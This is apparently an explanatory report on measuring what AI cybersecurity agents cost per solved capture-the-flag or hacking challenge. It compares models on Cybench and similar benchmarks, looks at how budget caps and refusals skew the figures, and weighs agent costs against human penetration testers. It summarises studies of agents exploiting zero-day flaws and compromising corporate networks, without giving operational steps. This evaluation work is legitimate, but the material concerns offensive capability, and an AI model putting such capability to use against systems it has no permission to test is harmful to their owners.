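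Agent A looks cheaper if only successful attempts count, even though B did the same work for half the price and also solved a challenge that A could not. B's average is higher because the extra solve was expensive. Counting only successful attempts can make an agent look worse for solving something hard, and it leaves out the money spent on failures, so it is a poor basis for ranking agents with different solve rates. It does show a buyer roughly what a successful attempt costs.

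Comparing costs only on challenges that every agent solved removes the difference in difficulty, but it also discards challenge 3, which may be the best reason to choose B. Adding one more weak agent can shrink the set of shared challenges and change the costs reported for all the others. This method also still leaves out the money spent on failures.

Dividing all spending by solves comes closest to what an operator pays, but the result depends on when the agent stops trying unsolved challenges. If B had spent $10 on challenge 4 before stopping, its cost per solve would have been $5.83, and A would have been cheaper. The other two figures would not have changed.

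### D-CIPHER and EnIGMA

An early comparison of two CTF agents shows how much the software around a model affects its cost. EnIGMA, from 2024, used one main agent with interactive security tools. In D-CIPHER, from early 2025, one agent explored the challenge and wrote a prompt, a planner broke the problem into tasks, and a series of executors carried them out. *D-CIPHER* compares the two systems on three sets of challenges and reports each one's solve rate and the average cost of the challenges it solved.

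| Challenges | Model | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5%, $0.35 | 19.0%, $0.52 |
| NYU CTF Bench | GPT-4o | 9.5%, $0.62 | 10.5%, $0.22 |
| NYU CTF Bench | GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0%, $0.79 | 6.5%, $0.46 |
| Cybench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0%, $0.91 | 22.5%, $0.30 |
| Cybench | GPT-4o | 12.5%, $0.61 | 12.5%, $0.08 |
| HackTheBox | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0%, $0.53 | 44.0%, $0.49 |
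| HackTheBox | GPT-4o | 16.3%, $1.71 | 16.0%, $0.16 |

With the two GPT models, D-CIPHER's average cost was roughly 2 to 10 times lower. Solve rates hardly changed, so the lower average is unlikely to be simply the result of D-CIPHER solving fewer hard challenges. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench, where D-CIPHER's average cost was about 50% higher but it also solved many more challenges. If the additional challenges were harder, they could have raised the average even if D-CIPHER was cheaper on the challenges both agents solved. Comparing costs on only those shared challenges would show whether it was.

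The models changed as well as the harness, because the EnIGMA figures come from its own earlier paper and providers had updated their models since. When D-CIPHER re-ran an older, simpler agent on recent versions of the models, that agent came close to EnIGMA's results on NYU CTF Bench.

The spending limits might have differed too. D-CIPHER stopped at $3 per challenge, but its paper copies EnIGMA's averages without restating EnIGMA's cap. Because the average includes only solved challenges, a cap can lower it by turning expensive solves into failures. If EnIGMA had a higher cap, its average could include solves costing $4 or $5, which D-CIPHER's cap ruled out. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, later avoided this problem by giving both agents about $3 per attempt.

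Removing parts of D-CIPHER while keeping the model and the cap the same gives cleaner evidence. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on NYU CTF Bench, the full system solved 19% of the challenges at an average of $0.52. Without the planner it solved 14% at $0.36, and without the agent that writes the opening prompt it solved 22% at $0.74. The most expensive version cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A dollar figure therefore describes a whole agent, including its model, harness and settings, so "the cost per solve of GPT-4o" is not meaningful on its own.

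All of these averages leave out failed attempts, which probably made up most of the spending. On NYU CTF Bench, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38 of 200 challenges, and attempts most often ended by hitting the $3 cap. If every failure had used the full $3, counting failures would raise the cost per solve from $0.52 to $13.31. If half had used the full $3 and the rest had cost nothing, it would be $6.91.

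### Medians, best runs and three attempts

Evaluators outside these two papers use different rules. Quesma, a software company, runs BinaryAudit, a set of 33 tasks in which agents mostly look for hidden backdoors in compiled programs. For each task, BinaryAudit reports the median cost of successful runs across the models tested. Using the median keeps one unusually expensive run from skewing the figure, but it also hides money that was spent on expensive runs.

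BinaryAudit's median cost per successful run leaves out the money spent on failed runs. The median was $0.30 on one task, where agents passed 20% of the time, and $0.35 on another, where they passed 51% of the time. If failures cost about as much as successes, one success costs around $1.50 on the first task and $0.69 on the second. On the hardest task that any agent passed, a median of $1.04 and a pass rate of 3% suggest a cost of about $35 per success.

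Quesma also lists the cheapest single run for each task, often one or two cents. A user should expect to pay more than this, because nobody knows in advance which run will be cheapest. The minimum can also fall, but never rise, as Quesma adds more runs.

The robot security company Alias Robotics allows much more spending. In Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026), *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, agents had three attempts and up to $40 in model fees for each Cybench challenge, with limits on time and the number of interactions. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Under those rules, the company's alias2 model solved 25 of 33 challenges.

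Counting a challenge as solved if any of three attempts succeeds hides differences in reliability. Suppose two agents each cost $1 per attempt, and one solves a challenge every time while the other solves it once in three attempts. After three attempts, each has solved one challenge for $3. Dividing that $3 by the number of successful attempts gives $1 for the reliable agent and $3 for the other. An operator who stops at the first success would also pay $1 for the reliable agent, and up to $3 for the other.

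A $40 limit also allows a few challenges to account for most of the cost. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise an earlier evaluation of the company's CAI agent on 54 challenges, in which model fees came to $109. Of that, $93 went on challenges about exploiting flaws in compiled programs. The average of about $2 per challenge is therefore a poor guide to the cost of challenges in any one category.

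### What a report has to state

Published costs can be hard to check. In DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues report a cost of about $70 per sweep and list each model's price and average token use per challenge. If every token is charged at the cheaper input rate, one attempt by each model at each challenge costs about $1,300. A 90% caching discount on every token would still leave about $130. The token counts might cover several attempts, or the sweep might be smaller than it sounds, but the paper doesn't show how the token counts lead to the reported cost.

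Anyone who wants to reproduce a cost per solve needs at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Price date | The date of the price list and the rate for each type of token, including any temporary discount |
| Provider | The company that ran the model, the speed or batch service used, and any other model that answered part of the work |
| Caching | Whether the cost is the billed or the full price, with separate counts of new, stored, reread and written tokens |
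| Cap | The limit in dollars, tokens, steps or time, and whether it applies to an attempt or a challenge |
| Attempts | How many the agent made, whether it stopped at the first success, and whether the divisor is successful attempts or solved challenges |
| Failures | Whether the total includes wrong answers, refusals, attempts stopped at the cap, and crashes |

The date of the prices matters even over a few weeks. For example, OpenAI's promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end on November 30, 2026. The provider matters most for open-weight models, because several companies may sell the same model at different prices. Kassianik and colleagues averaged the prices of three providers. Some models have no list price, and for one of these *PersonaCUABench* reports only the number of tokens used.

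With token counts for each category, readers can recalculate a cost when prices change or when they prefer another convention. *TreasuryQA Bench* gives those counts along with its prices, which made it possible to calculate above what Opus and Argon would have cost without caching. It also reports that one attempt by the model Kimi recorded no tokens and was counted as zero in the average, so Kimi's reported cost is slightly too low.

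## A comparison of current models on Cybench

Kassianik and colleagues reported most of these items when they compared eight models on Cybench between May and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the study is still useful because it gives solve rates, refusals and total spending for models run in the same harness.

The harness gave each model a command line, Python, and up to three answer submissions per attempt. When the transcript filled 90% of the model's context window, the harness compressed it. Most models made three attempts at each of 39 challenges, or 117 attempts per model. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 challenges, but this version of Cybench omits one because of its software license. The harness stopped an attempt once its model fees passed a budget cap, usually $2.10, and counted it as a failure. The models were not told about the cap.

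| Model | Cap per attempt | Solve rate | Refused attempts | Total spending | Reported cost per solve | Inferred cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
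| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $36.63 | $1.43 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $64.58 | $3.78 | $1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $1.55 | $0.42 | $0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | $1.64 | none | none |

GPT-5.5 solved the most challenges. Claude Opus 4.8, with a $2.10 cap, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, with an $0.80 cap, tied at 76%. DeepSeek v4 Pro had a lower cap than the other models, and its result is hard to reconcile with other published figures for it.

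### Three attempts in the bill, one in the divisor

The reported cost per solve is total spending divided by the number of challenges the model would solve if it tried each one once. For example, 94.1% of 39 challenges is 36.7 for GPT-5.5, so its total spending of $42.47 works out to $1.16 per solve.

The spending, however, almost certainly covers all three attempts at each challenge. Opus cost $94.58, but 39 attempts with a $2.10 cap could have cost at most about $81.90. The Flash row with the $0.80 cap also suggests this. If its $30.43 had paid for just 39 attempts, they would have averaged 78 cents each, so even the attempts that found a flag and stopped would have used nearly their whole allowance. Some totals in the study include the cost of runs that crashed and were restarted, which could push a total over the limit, but the study's run log lists no such restarts for either row.

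Irregular's definition counts every successful attempt. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 attempts, so by that definition it cost about $0.39 per success, a third of the reported $1.16. This is an inference from the caps, but the totals are hard to explain any other way.

The correction divides every row by about three, so it keeps the models in the same order but affects comparisons with other studies. Dhakal and colleagues' results for Codex with GPT-5 work out to about 40 cents per solve on deliberately vulnerable websites. GPT-5.5's uncorrected cost of $1.16 per solve is almost three times that, while its corrected cost of $0.39 is about the same. Neither comparison is exact because the challenges were different, but a threefold error could easily be mistaken for a real difference between agents.

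### Why the model that refused looks cheapest

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solve in the table, although it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 attempts and succeeded in the other 11. The harness ended an attempt at the first refusal, which it detected from a content-filter notice from the provider or a message with an apology or policy phrase and no command. Sol's attempts therefore cost 1.3 cents on average, and its failures added almost nothing to the total cost.

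Sol was capable of a higher solve rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives it a score of 96.7% on 63 CTF challenges that OpenAI chose because an earlier model rarely solved them. It also reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Kassianik and colleagues ran Sol again on July 23 from an account OpenAI had verified for security work, and it solved 87.2% of the Cybench challenges.

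The result therefore depends on the customer's account as well as the model. OpenAI's verification program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is for people testing systems they own or have permission to test. Approval is not automatic, and OpenAI warns that approved users may still get refusals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access: Daybreak Blue, which provides Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red, which provides a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

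Removing those guardrails barely changed how often Sol completed harder requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an internal test of advanced security requests, such as chaining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Sol's 87.2% on Cybench is therefore a poor predictor of how often a verified customer would get help with more advanced work.

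Claude Fable 5 is the extreme case, solving no challenges in 117 attempts that cost $1.64 in total. Irregular recommends that anyone who reports an unsolved task state how much they spent before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Fable's refusals were expected, because Anthropic had announced that the model's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in tests where nobody tried to evade them (SC Media, *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*).

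Refusals also affected rows that look normal. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 attempts and refused the other seven. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77, refused 39 and failed one for another reason. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 93, refused 10 and failed 14. Luna finished almost 14 percentage points ahead of Terra, but Terra succeeded in a larger share of the attempts it did not refuse. That fits OpenAI's own CTF results, in which Terra outscored Luna. OpenAI gave Sol and Terra an added layer of monitoring that can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. The attempts Terra refused may have been harder than average, however, so its share might have fallen if it had tried them all.

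### How a ratio rewards easy work

An agent's cost per solve stays about the same if it refuses challenges at random. Refusing half of them at almost no cost roughly halves both its spending and its number of solves. Cost per solve falls when the agent refuses the expensive challenges.

A hypothetical agent solves 30 easy challenges for 20 cents each and 10 hard ones for $3 each, spending $36 in total, or 90 cents per solve. If it refused the hard challenges, its cost per solve would fall by more than three quarters, to 20 cents, even though it would solve 10 fewer challenges.

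Something similar may explain why Sol cost 14 cents per successful attempt while GPT-5.5 cost 39. Each step gives the safeguards another chance to intervene, so the 11 attempts that got through were probably short. Sol may also be more efficient. We can't separate these explanations from the totals alone, and 11 successes are a weak basis for a ranking anyway.

A benchmark's choice of challenges can affect the cost per success much more than refusals do. Irregular reports results for one of the leading models of late 2025 on two hard challenges. On a challenge about misused cryptography, the model succeeded 1.7% of the time at $3.81 an attempt, or an expected $224 per success. On another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 an attempt, or $965 per success. These costs are hundreds or thousands of times higher than GPT-5.5's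 cost per success on Cybench, mostly because the challenges were harder.

Cost per solve should appear beside the solve rate, because a reader who sees "14 cents, 9.4%" is unlikely to buy Sol for testing 39 systems. Some leaderboards already print both accuracy and cost, which lets readers rule out poor choices without deciding how much a solve is worth to them. For example, with a $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than Flash and cost less in total, so a buyer had no reason to choose Flash at that setting unless they needed an open-weight model or wanted to avoid refusals.

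### What one more solve costs

The two rows for DeepSeek v4 Flash come from a single set of attempts. Kassianik and colleagues let the model spend up to $2.10 per attempt, then used the logs to add up its spending after each model call. They applied a retrospective cap by marking an attempt as a failure if its total passed $0.80.

The method is cheap and avoids comparing a lucky set of attempts with an unlucky one. It works well here because the models had no information about the cap, so a real limit of $0.80 would not have made Flash hurry or give up on an idea early. But a replay can't show what a model would have done with more money than it originally had. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, shows no gain above $0.80 because its real cap was $0.75.

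| Flash's cap | Successful attempts | Total spending | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 89 | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| $2.10 | 101 | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| Added by the higher cap | 12 | $18.45 | $1.54 |

The last row is the marginal cost per solve, or the extra spending divided by the extra solves. It is roughly $1.50, more than four times the average cost per solve under the lower cap. At $0.80, 28 attempts had not found a flag, and 12 of them found one when allowed to continue. The operator also had to pay for the other 16, because there was no way to know in advance which attempts would fail.

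An operator deciding whether to raise the cap needs the marginal cost per solve. The average solve under the $2.10 cap costs 48 cents, but the last 12 cost about $1.54 each. If a solve is worth $1 to the operator, the operator would lose money on those 12, even though the average is below $1.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 attempts. Kassianik and colleagues put the gain from the higher cap at 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 17.1 points. That interval corresponds to between 5 and 20 additional successes, so if the extra spending stayed at $18.45, the marginal cost could be from about $0.90 to $3.70 per additional success.

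The same calculation can compare raising the cap with switching models. Moving from Flash with the $0.80 cap to GPT-5.5 with the $2.10 cap would add $12.04 in spending and 21 successful attempts, or 57 cents for each extra success, which is much cheaper than letting Flash run longer. On a different benchmark, which tests finding and fixing software flaws, a Vals AI leaderboard lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 39.3% and 29 cents a test, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning at 29.5% and 9 cents. Sol costs about 74 cents per success on average and Nemotron about 31 cents, but each additional success gained by switching from Nemotron to Sol costs about $2.

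AISI and Irregular calculated the average cost per solve at many budgets on difficult challenges and found that it first fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a very small budget, an agent spends money on every attempt but rarely has time to finish. A larger budget lets more attempts succeed, but eventually most of the extra money goes to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. The average falls while an extra solve costs less than the current average, and rises once it costs more. Flash had already passed its lowest average cost by the time its cap went from $0.80 to $2.10.

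AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success for each set of tasks, because an arbitrary budget can overstate the cost of a success. But an evaluator who stops at that budget will miss challenges that the agent needs more money to solve. On Cybench, stopping there would have missed at least 12 of Flash's 101 successes.

### Rankings at different budgets

Kassianik and colleagues extended the replay method to every budget up to the cap. For each budget, they calculated the share of attempts that had succeeded at or below that cost. The resulting curve never falls as the budget grows, and its shape shows how much a model depends on long attempts.

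| Model | Solve rate within $0.80 | Solve rate at full cap | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June run) | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |

GPT-5.5's curve is nearly flat above $0.80 because only three of its 110 successful attempts cost more than that. About a quarter of Opus's did, so a low cap lowers Opus's score far more than GPT-5.5's. These three models rank in the same order at either cap, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus shrinks from 36 percentage points at the lower cap to 20 at the higher one. If an evaluator gave Opus $2.10 and Flash only $0.80, Opus would appear to have caught up with Flash.

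The cap can also change which model is cheapest. Kassianik and colleagues describe Flash as the most cost-efficient model, but they gave Flash a cap of $0.80 and GPT-5.5 a cap of $2.10. When both had a $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 cost 39 cents per successful attempt and Flash cost 48 cents. With an $0.80 cap for both, Flash would have cost 34 cents and GPT-5.5 probably between 36 and 40 cents, assuming that GPT-5.5's refused attempts ended early. That difference is too small to establish which model is cheaper at the lower cap, especially since GPT-5.5's total may include some spending on interrupted runs.

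Limiting tool calls instead of dollars could change the results more. Flash averaged 145 calls per attempt on Cybench, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. Most models had found nearly all their flags within about 50 calls, while Flash was still finding new ones after 800. Dividing total spending by total calls gives about 0.3 cents per call for Flash and 1.8 cents for GPT-5.5. Flash can therefore make many more calls under a dollar limit, an advantage it would lose under a call limit.

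*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports this effect on another security benchmark, CTI-REALM. Its standard rules allow 70 messages, and a model that reaches the limit gets no credit, even for stages it completed. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached that limit in 12 of 50 attempts, but never reached the limit when it was raised to 250. The shorter limit makes the test partly a measure of how quickly models finish, and models that use more messages don't necessarily give worse answers.

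On defensive work, extra spending seemed to improve scores little. Kassianik and colleagues gave the models 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public Splunk contest in which players investigate attacks by searching a company's computer logs. Opus earned 93.9% of the points for $28.80, while GPT-5.5 earned 81.0% for $56.42, the reverse of their order on Cybench. Doubling Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, but this is weak evidence because Flash spent less in the run with the higher cap, $39.29 instead of $43.50. In the replays, which are more informative, going from $0.80 to $2.10 added nothing for Flash, 2.6 percentage points for Opus and 6.9 for GPT-5.5. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money often paid for more searches after an agent had already missed the important evidence. The scores are an unreliable measure of skill because the contest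 is old and public. Given only the questions and no tools, Opus still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%.

### Solve rate at a fixed budget

The main alternative to cost per solve is the solve rate at a fixed budget, where every agent gets the same allowance and the evaluator counts how many challenges it solves. AISI, for example, has compared models on 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An agent can't improve its solve rate by refusing challenges or skipping hard ones, because both count as failures. On Cybench with a $2.10 cap, Sol ranks near the bottom by this measure, which is where a buyer with an ordinary account would want it ranked.

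The main weakness of a solve rate at $2.10 is that it doesn't account for unspent money. GPT-5.5 used an average of 36 cents per attempt and Opus used 81 cents, but the measure counts both as if they had used the full allowance. With $2.10 to spend on a whole challenge, an operator could afford five average attempts with GPT-5.5 but only two with Opus.

Irregular also objects that results under a fixed limit reflect both an agent's ability and an arbitrary cutoff. It proposes setting the limit at what a relevant attacker could afford. That is sensible, but evaluators must then choose an attacker, and a lone criminal and a state agency would lead to very different limits.

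A larger budget can raise both the solve rate and the cost per solved challenge. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget gives six times the solve rate, but if failed attempts use their full allowance, it needs at least 117 million tokens per success, compared with about 40 million for the smaller budget. An attacker looking for any weak target would prefer many short attempts, but someone who has to solve a particular hard task may never succeed with short attempts, however many they make.

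A fixed budget also has to be small enough to show differences between agents. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a small cybersecurity model, includes newer results under Alias Robotics' rules, which allow three attempts and up to $40 per challenge. The company's alias3 model solved 28 of 33 Cybench challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 27, and *CT0* concludes that this test no longer distinguishes the strongest models. *CT0* replaces it with a test that splits the original 40 challenges into 171 guided steps, with one attempt at each and a small fixed budget. The best reference model scored 56.1% on this test, which leaves room for stronger models to score higher.

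Those results also show that knowing the budgets isn't enough to compare two solve rates. GPT-5.5 solved 82% of the challenges under the $40 rules, which credited the best of three attempts. It solved 94% in Kassianik and colleagues' study, with about a twentieth of the money and no such credit. The studies used different harnesses and selections of challenges, and together these differences evidently mattered more than the extra money.

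### Limits of the comparison

Kassianik and colleagues call their experiments observational. They did not run every model under the same conditions in a random order. They advise readers to treat each row as one model in one setup, not as part of a universal ranking. The GPT-5.6 models and Fable ran with high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.5 used its standard setting. Some caps applied during the attempts and others only in the replays.

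The number of challenges is also small. To estimate the uncertainty, Kassianik and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of challenges from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's solve rate was 87.2% to 99.2%. Its lead over Flash was 7.7 percentage points, with an interval of 1.7 to 15.4, so GPT-5.5 was probably better on challenges like these, but perhaps only slightly. The researchers call these intervals descriptive checks and give none for the GPT-5.6 models or Fable.

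The intervals are for solve rates, not dollars, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 39 and 48 cents would remain on another set of challenges. The gap between Opus and the cheaper models is much wider. Kassianik and colleagues also ran Opus twice with the $2.10 cap and got similar solve rates, 74.4% in June and 76.2% in July.

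## The price of a human professional's time

On Cybench, GPT-5.5 cost 39 cents per successful attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash cost 48 cents. To judge whether agents are cheap compared with people, evaluators estimate a human baseline cost, which is the price of having a qualified person do the same task. The basic calculation is hours multiplied by an hourly rate. Published comparisons have estimated that agents are from about three to several hundred times cheaper than a human, and the estimate of the human cost is usually less reliable than that of the agent cost.

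### Hours, rates and failures

Experts sometimes fail too, so a fair comparison applies the cost-of-pass formula to them as well as to the model. If an expert spends an average of t hours on a task at w dollars an hour and succeeds with probability q, the expected cost of one success is

h = tw / q

An expert who charges $60 an hour, spends two hours on each challenge and solves three out of four costs $160 per solve. Ignoring the success rate gives $120. Most published comparisons ignore it, and *Cost-of-Pass* does the same for its human fallback.

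Leaving out human failures matters most for hard challenges, such as those that even technical users failed to solve in the earlier RAND study that Sperisen and colleagues followed up. Suppose someone paid $30 an hour works on such a challenge for eight hours and has a one in ten chance of solving it. Each attempt costs $240, so each solve costs $2,400 on average. Counting only the $240 makes agents look less competitive than they are.

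*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reports that an agent attacking a company-style Windows network cost an average of $17.47 for each account it fully compromised. Its cost analysis compares this with a tester's average pay of $53.09 an hour and with company fees of $100 to $300 an hour, but doesn't estimate how long a tester would need. Dividing the agent's cost by the hourly rate gives a break-even time. At $53.09 an hour, the agent is cheaper if a tester would need more than about 20 minutes per account. At $300 an hour, it is cheaper if a tester would need more than about three and a half minutes.

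### Salaries and consultancy fees

The right hourly rate depends on who is paying. A company that employs penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission and report the flaws, can start from their salaries. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites an American average of $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour for 52 weeks of 40 hours. An hour's work costs more than that, because employers also pay for holidays, benefits and equipment.

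A company without its own testers has to hire a consultancy, whose fees also cover management, insurance and the time between jobs. *G Cloud 14* (2026), a price list from a British government marketplace, lists an eight-hour day of penetration testing at £1,200 (£150 an hour) and a day of red-team work, in which testers imitate a real attacker, at £1,800 (£225 an hour). QinetiQ (2024), a British defence company, listed most of its penetration testing at £1,080 to £1,250 a day.

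An agent can reasonably be compared with either a hired test or an employee, but the hourly rate for a hired test can be several times higher. Bug bounties avoid the hourly rate by paying outsiders for each flaw they report.

### Timed experts, estimates and contest records

The most direct way to find out how long a task takes is to time experts doing it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute has done this for over a third of the tasks in the suite it uses to track progress and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI warns that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed.

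Only a few of the timings are for the suite's six longest tasks, where a human would cost the most. Long tasks are expensive to time, since an expert paid $60 an hour costs $720 for a 12-hour task.

Contest records are free, and they come from people who were trying hard to win. At $60 an hour, one person working for the full first-solve time in *Cybench* would have cost from $2 for the quickest challenge to $1,494 for the longest. But first-solve times measure elapsed time rather than hours worked. The longest challenge would have cost $7,470 if five people had worked on it throughout, and much less if the team spent most of that time asleep or on other challenges.

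First-solve times also come from the fastest team in a strong field, so a typical employee would probably need longer. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used them as the main basis for estimating how long other CTF challenges take. Peters (2025) later summarised the result in *extending cyber task horizons*, writing that the best models of the time had an even chance of completing tasks that took a human about six minutes. The research group METR had found much longer times for software engineering, and Peters agreed that using winners' times could be a significant reason for the difference. If so, the models were replacing more than six minutes of an ordinary professional's work.

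### The estimates of 2024

Much of the early evidence that hacking agents might be cheaper than people came from three University of Illinois studies. In February, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 vulnerable websites. In April, a second study gave a similar agent descriptions of known flaws in real software, which produced the $8.80 cost per success discussed earlier. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2024) then withheld the descriptions, so the agents had to find the flaws themselves, as an attacker would with a zero-day vulnerability (one the system's owner doesn't know about). A planning agent explored each website and sent in specialist agents to look for flaws.

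All three divided the cost of an attempt by the success rate, so the agents' failures are included.

| Targets | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Agent's cost per success | Assumed human time | Human cost | Human cost ÷ agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable websites | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | 5 attempts of 20 minutes | About $80 | About 8 |
| Known flaws, with descriptions | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | 30 minutes | $25 | 2.8 |
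| Zero-day flaws | $4.39 | 18% | $24.40 | 90 minutes | $75 | 3.1 |

The researchers measured the agents' costs but largely guessed the human costs. Fang and colleagues assumed that a security analyst earns $100,000 a year, or about $50 an hour. After performing several of the hacks themselves, they estimated that checking a website for one vulnerability takes about 20 minutes, and they assumed that an analyst would need five attempts. The two later studies reused the $50 rate but made new time estimates. Because all three comparisons rely on the same assumption about pay, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

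The human cost depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts. If an analyst needed only one 20-minute attempt per website, it would fall from about $80 to $17, less than twice the agent's cost. The second study assumed a single attempt, which makes some sense because the analyst knows from the description which flaw to look for.

The studies also assumed that the human always succeeds eventually, whereas the agents often failed. The GPT-4 agent failed all five attempts on four of the 15 websites, and the team of agents exploited only 42% of the zero-day flaws within five attempts. Anyone who needed access to one of the remaining targets would have had to hire a human, whatever the price.

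Fang and colleagues called their figures rough approximations, meant mainly to give an intuition for the costs, and noted that a full analysis would require knowing how criminal hacking groups work internally. Zhu and colleagues described the cost of a human as higher than that of the agents, "but not dramatically higher".

The comparison for known flaws shows that the ratio means little without better human data. The table below keeps the agent's cost at $8.80 and changes only the human's rate and time. The four rates are the lowest rate in the studies discussed here, an average American salary, a mid-range consultancy fee and a high consultancy fee.

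| Hourly rate | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| $60 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| $159 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27.1 |
| $300 | 5.7 | 17.0 | 51.1 |

The human costs anywhere from slightly less than the agent to 51 times as much, depending on the combination of assumptions, and none of the combinations is unreasonable. Zhu and colleagues allowed 90 minutes to explore a website, while a skilled tester given a description could exploit some flaws in ten minutes.

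Cheaper models soon widened the gap. *AutoPT* (2024) reports that an agent using GPT-4o mini, a small model, cost about 2.4 cents per website, 99.6% less than a human, with a success rate of 41%. That implies a human cost of about $6 per website, so the ratio of roughly 250 comes from the agent's low cost and not from a high estimate of human time. The human cost is still based on an estimated duration and a figure from a salary website. Even if the 2.4 cents left out failed attempts, including them would still leave a ratio of about 100.

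### One tester's hour at two prices

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) compared models with a professional tester on 12 small Linux machines, each with a flaw that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. The tester spent an hour on them and solved nine. Dividing the cost of that hour by nine gives a cost per solved machine that includes the tester's failed attempts, which the Illinois studies had not counted.

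A later version of the paper gives costs for three kinds of customer. A company hiring outside testers would pay an assumed $159 an hour, three times a tester's average pay. A testing company deciding whether to replace its own staff would compare the agent's cost with their average pay of $53 an hour. The third customer wants to help its testers work faster, so the researchers gave the agent hints in place of a human's guidance. Model costs are based on July 2025 prices.

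| Option | Solved, out of 12 | Total cost | Cost per solved machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired tester | 9 | $159 | $17.67 |
| Salaried tester | 9 | $53 | $5.89 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, long transcript | 8 | $91.44 | $11.43 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, running summary | 8 | $12.32 | $1.54 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, running summary and hints | 10 | $7.86 | $0.79 |

The version of the agent that kept a running summary of its findings cost less than either a salaried tester or one hired for a fee. The version that kept rereading a long transcript cost less than the hired tester but almost twice as much as the salaried one.

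The cost of 79 cents per solve for an agent with hints leaves out the time of the person who would give them. If a tester on $53 an hour supplied the hints, about eight and a half minutes across all 12 machines, or 43 seconds per machine, would bring the cost per solve back up to $1.54. The benchmark's hints also always pointed to the right kind of flaw, while a real tester might work through a checklist of wrong suggestions first. Hints can still be worth paying for, because the agent solved two more machines with them.

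The tester's hour is better evidence than a guess, but it is a single hour on simple machines. One of the nine solves was also easier than it should have been, because the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine. The agent started each machine without that knowledge.

### A 12-hour task for $1.73

In spring 2026, AISI reported a much larger gap. GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in under 11 minutes for $1.73, while a human expert would need about 12 hours. At $50 an hour, the expert would cost $600, or 347 times as much as the agent. At Happe and colleagues' rate of $159 an hour for a hired tester, the expert would cost $1,908, or about 1,100 times as much.

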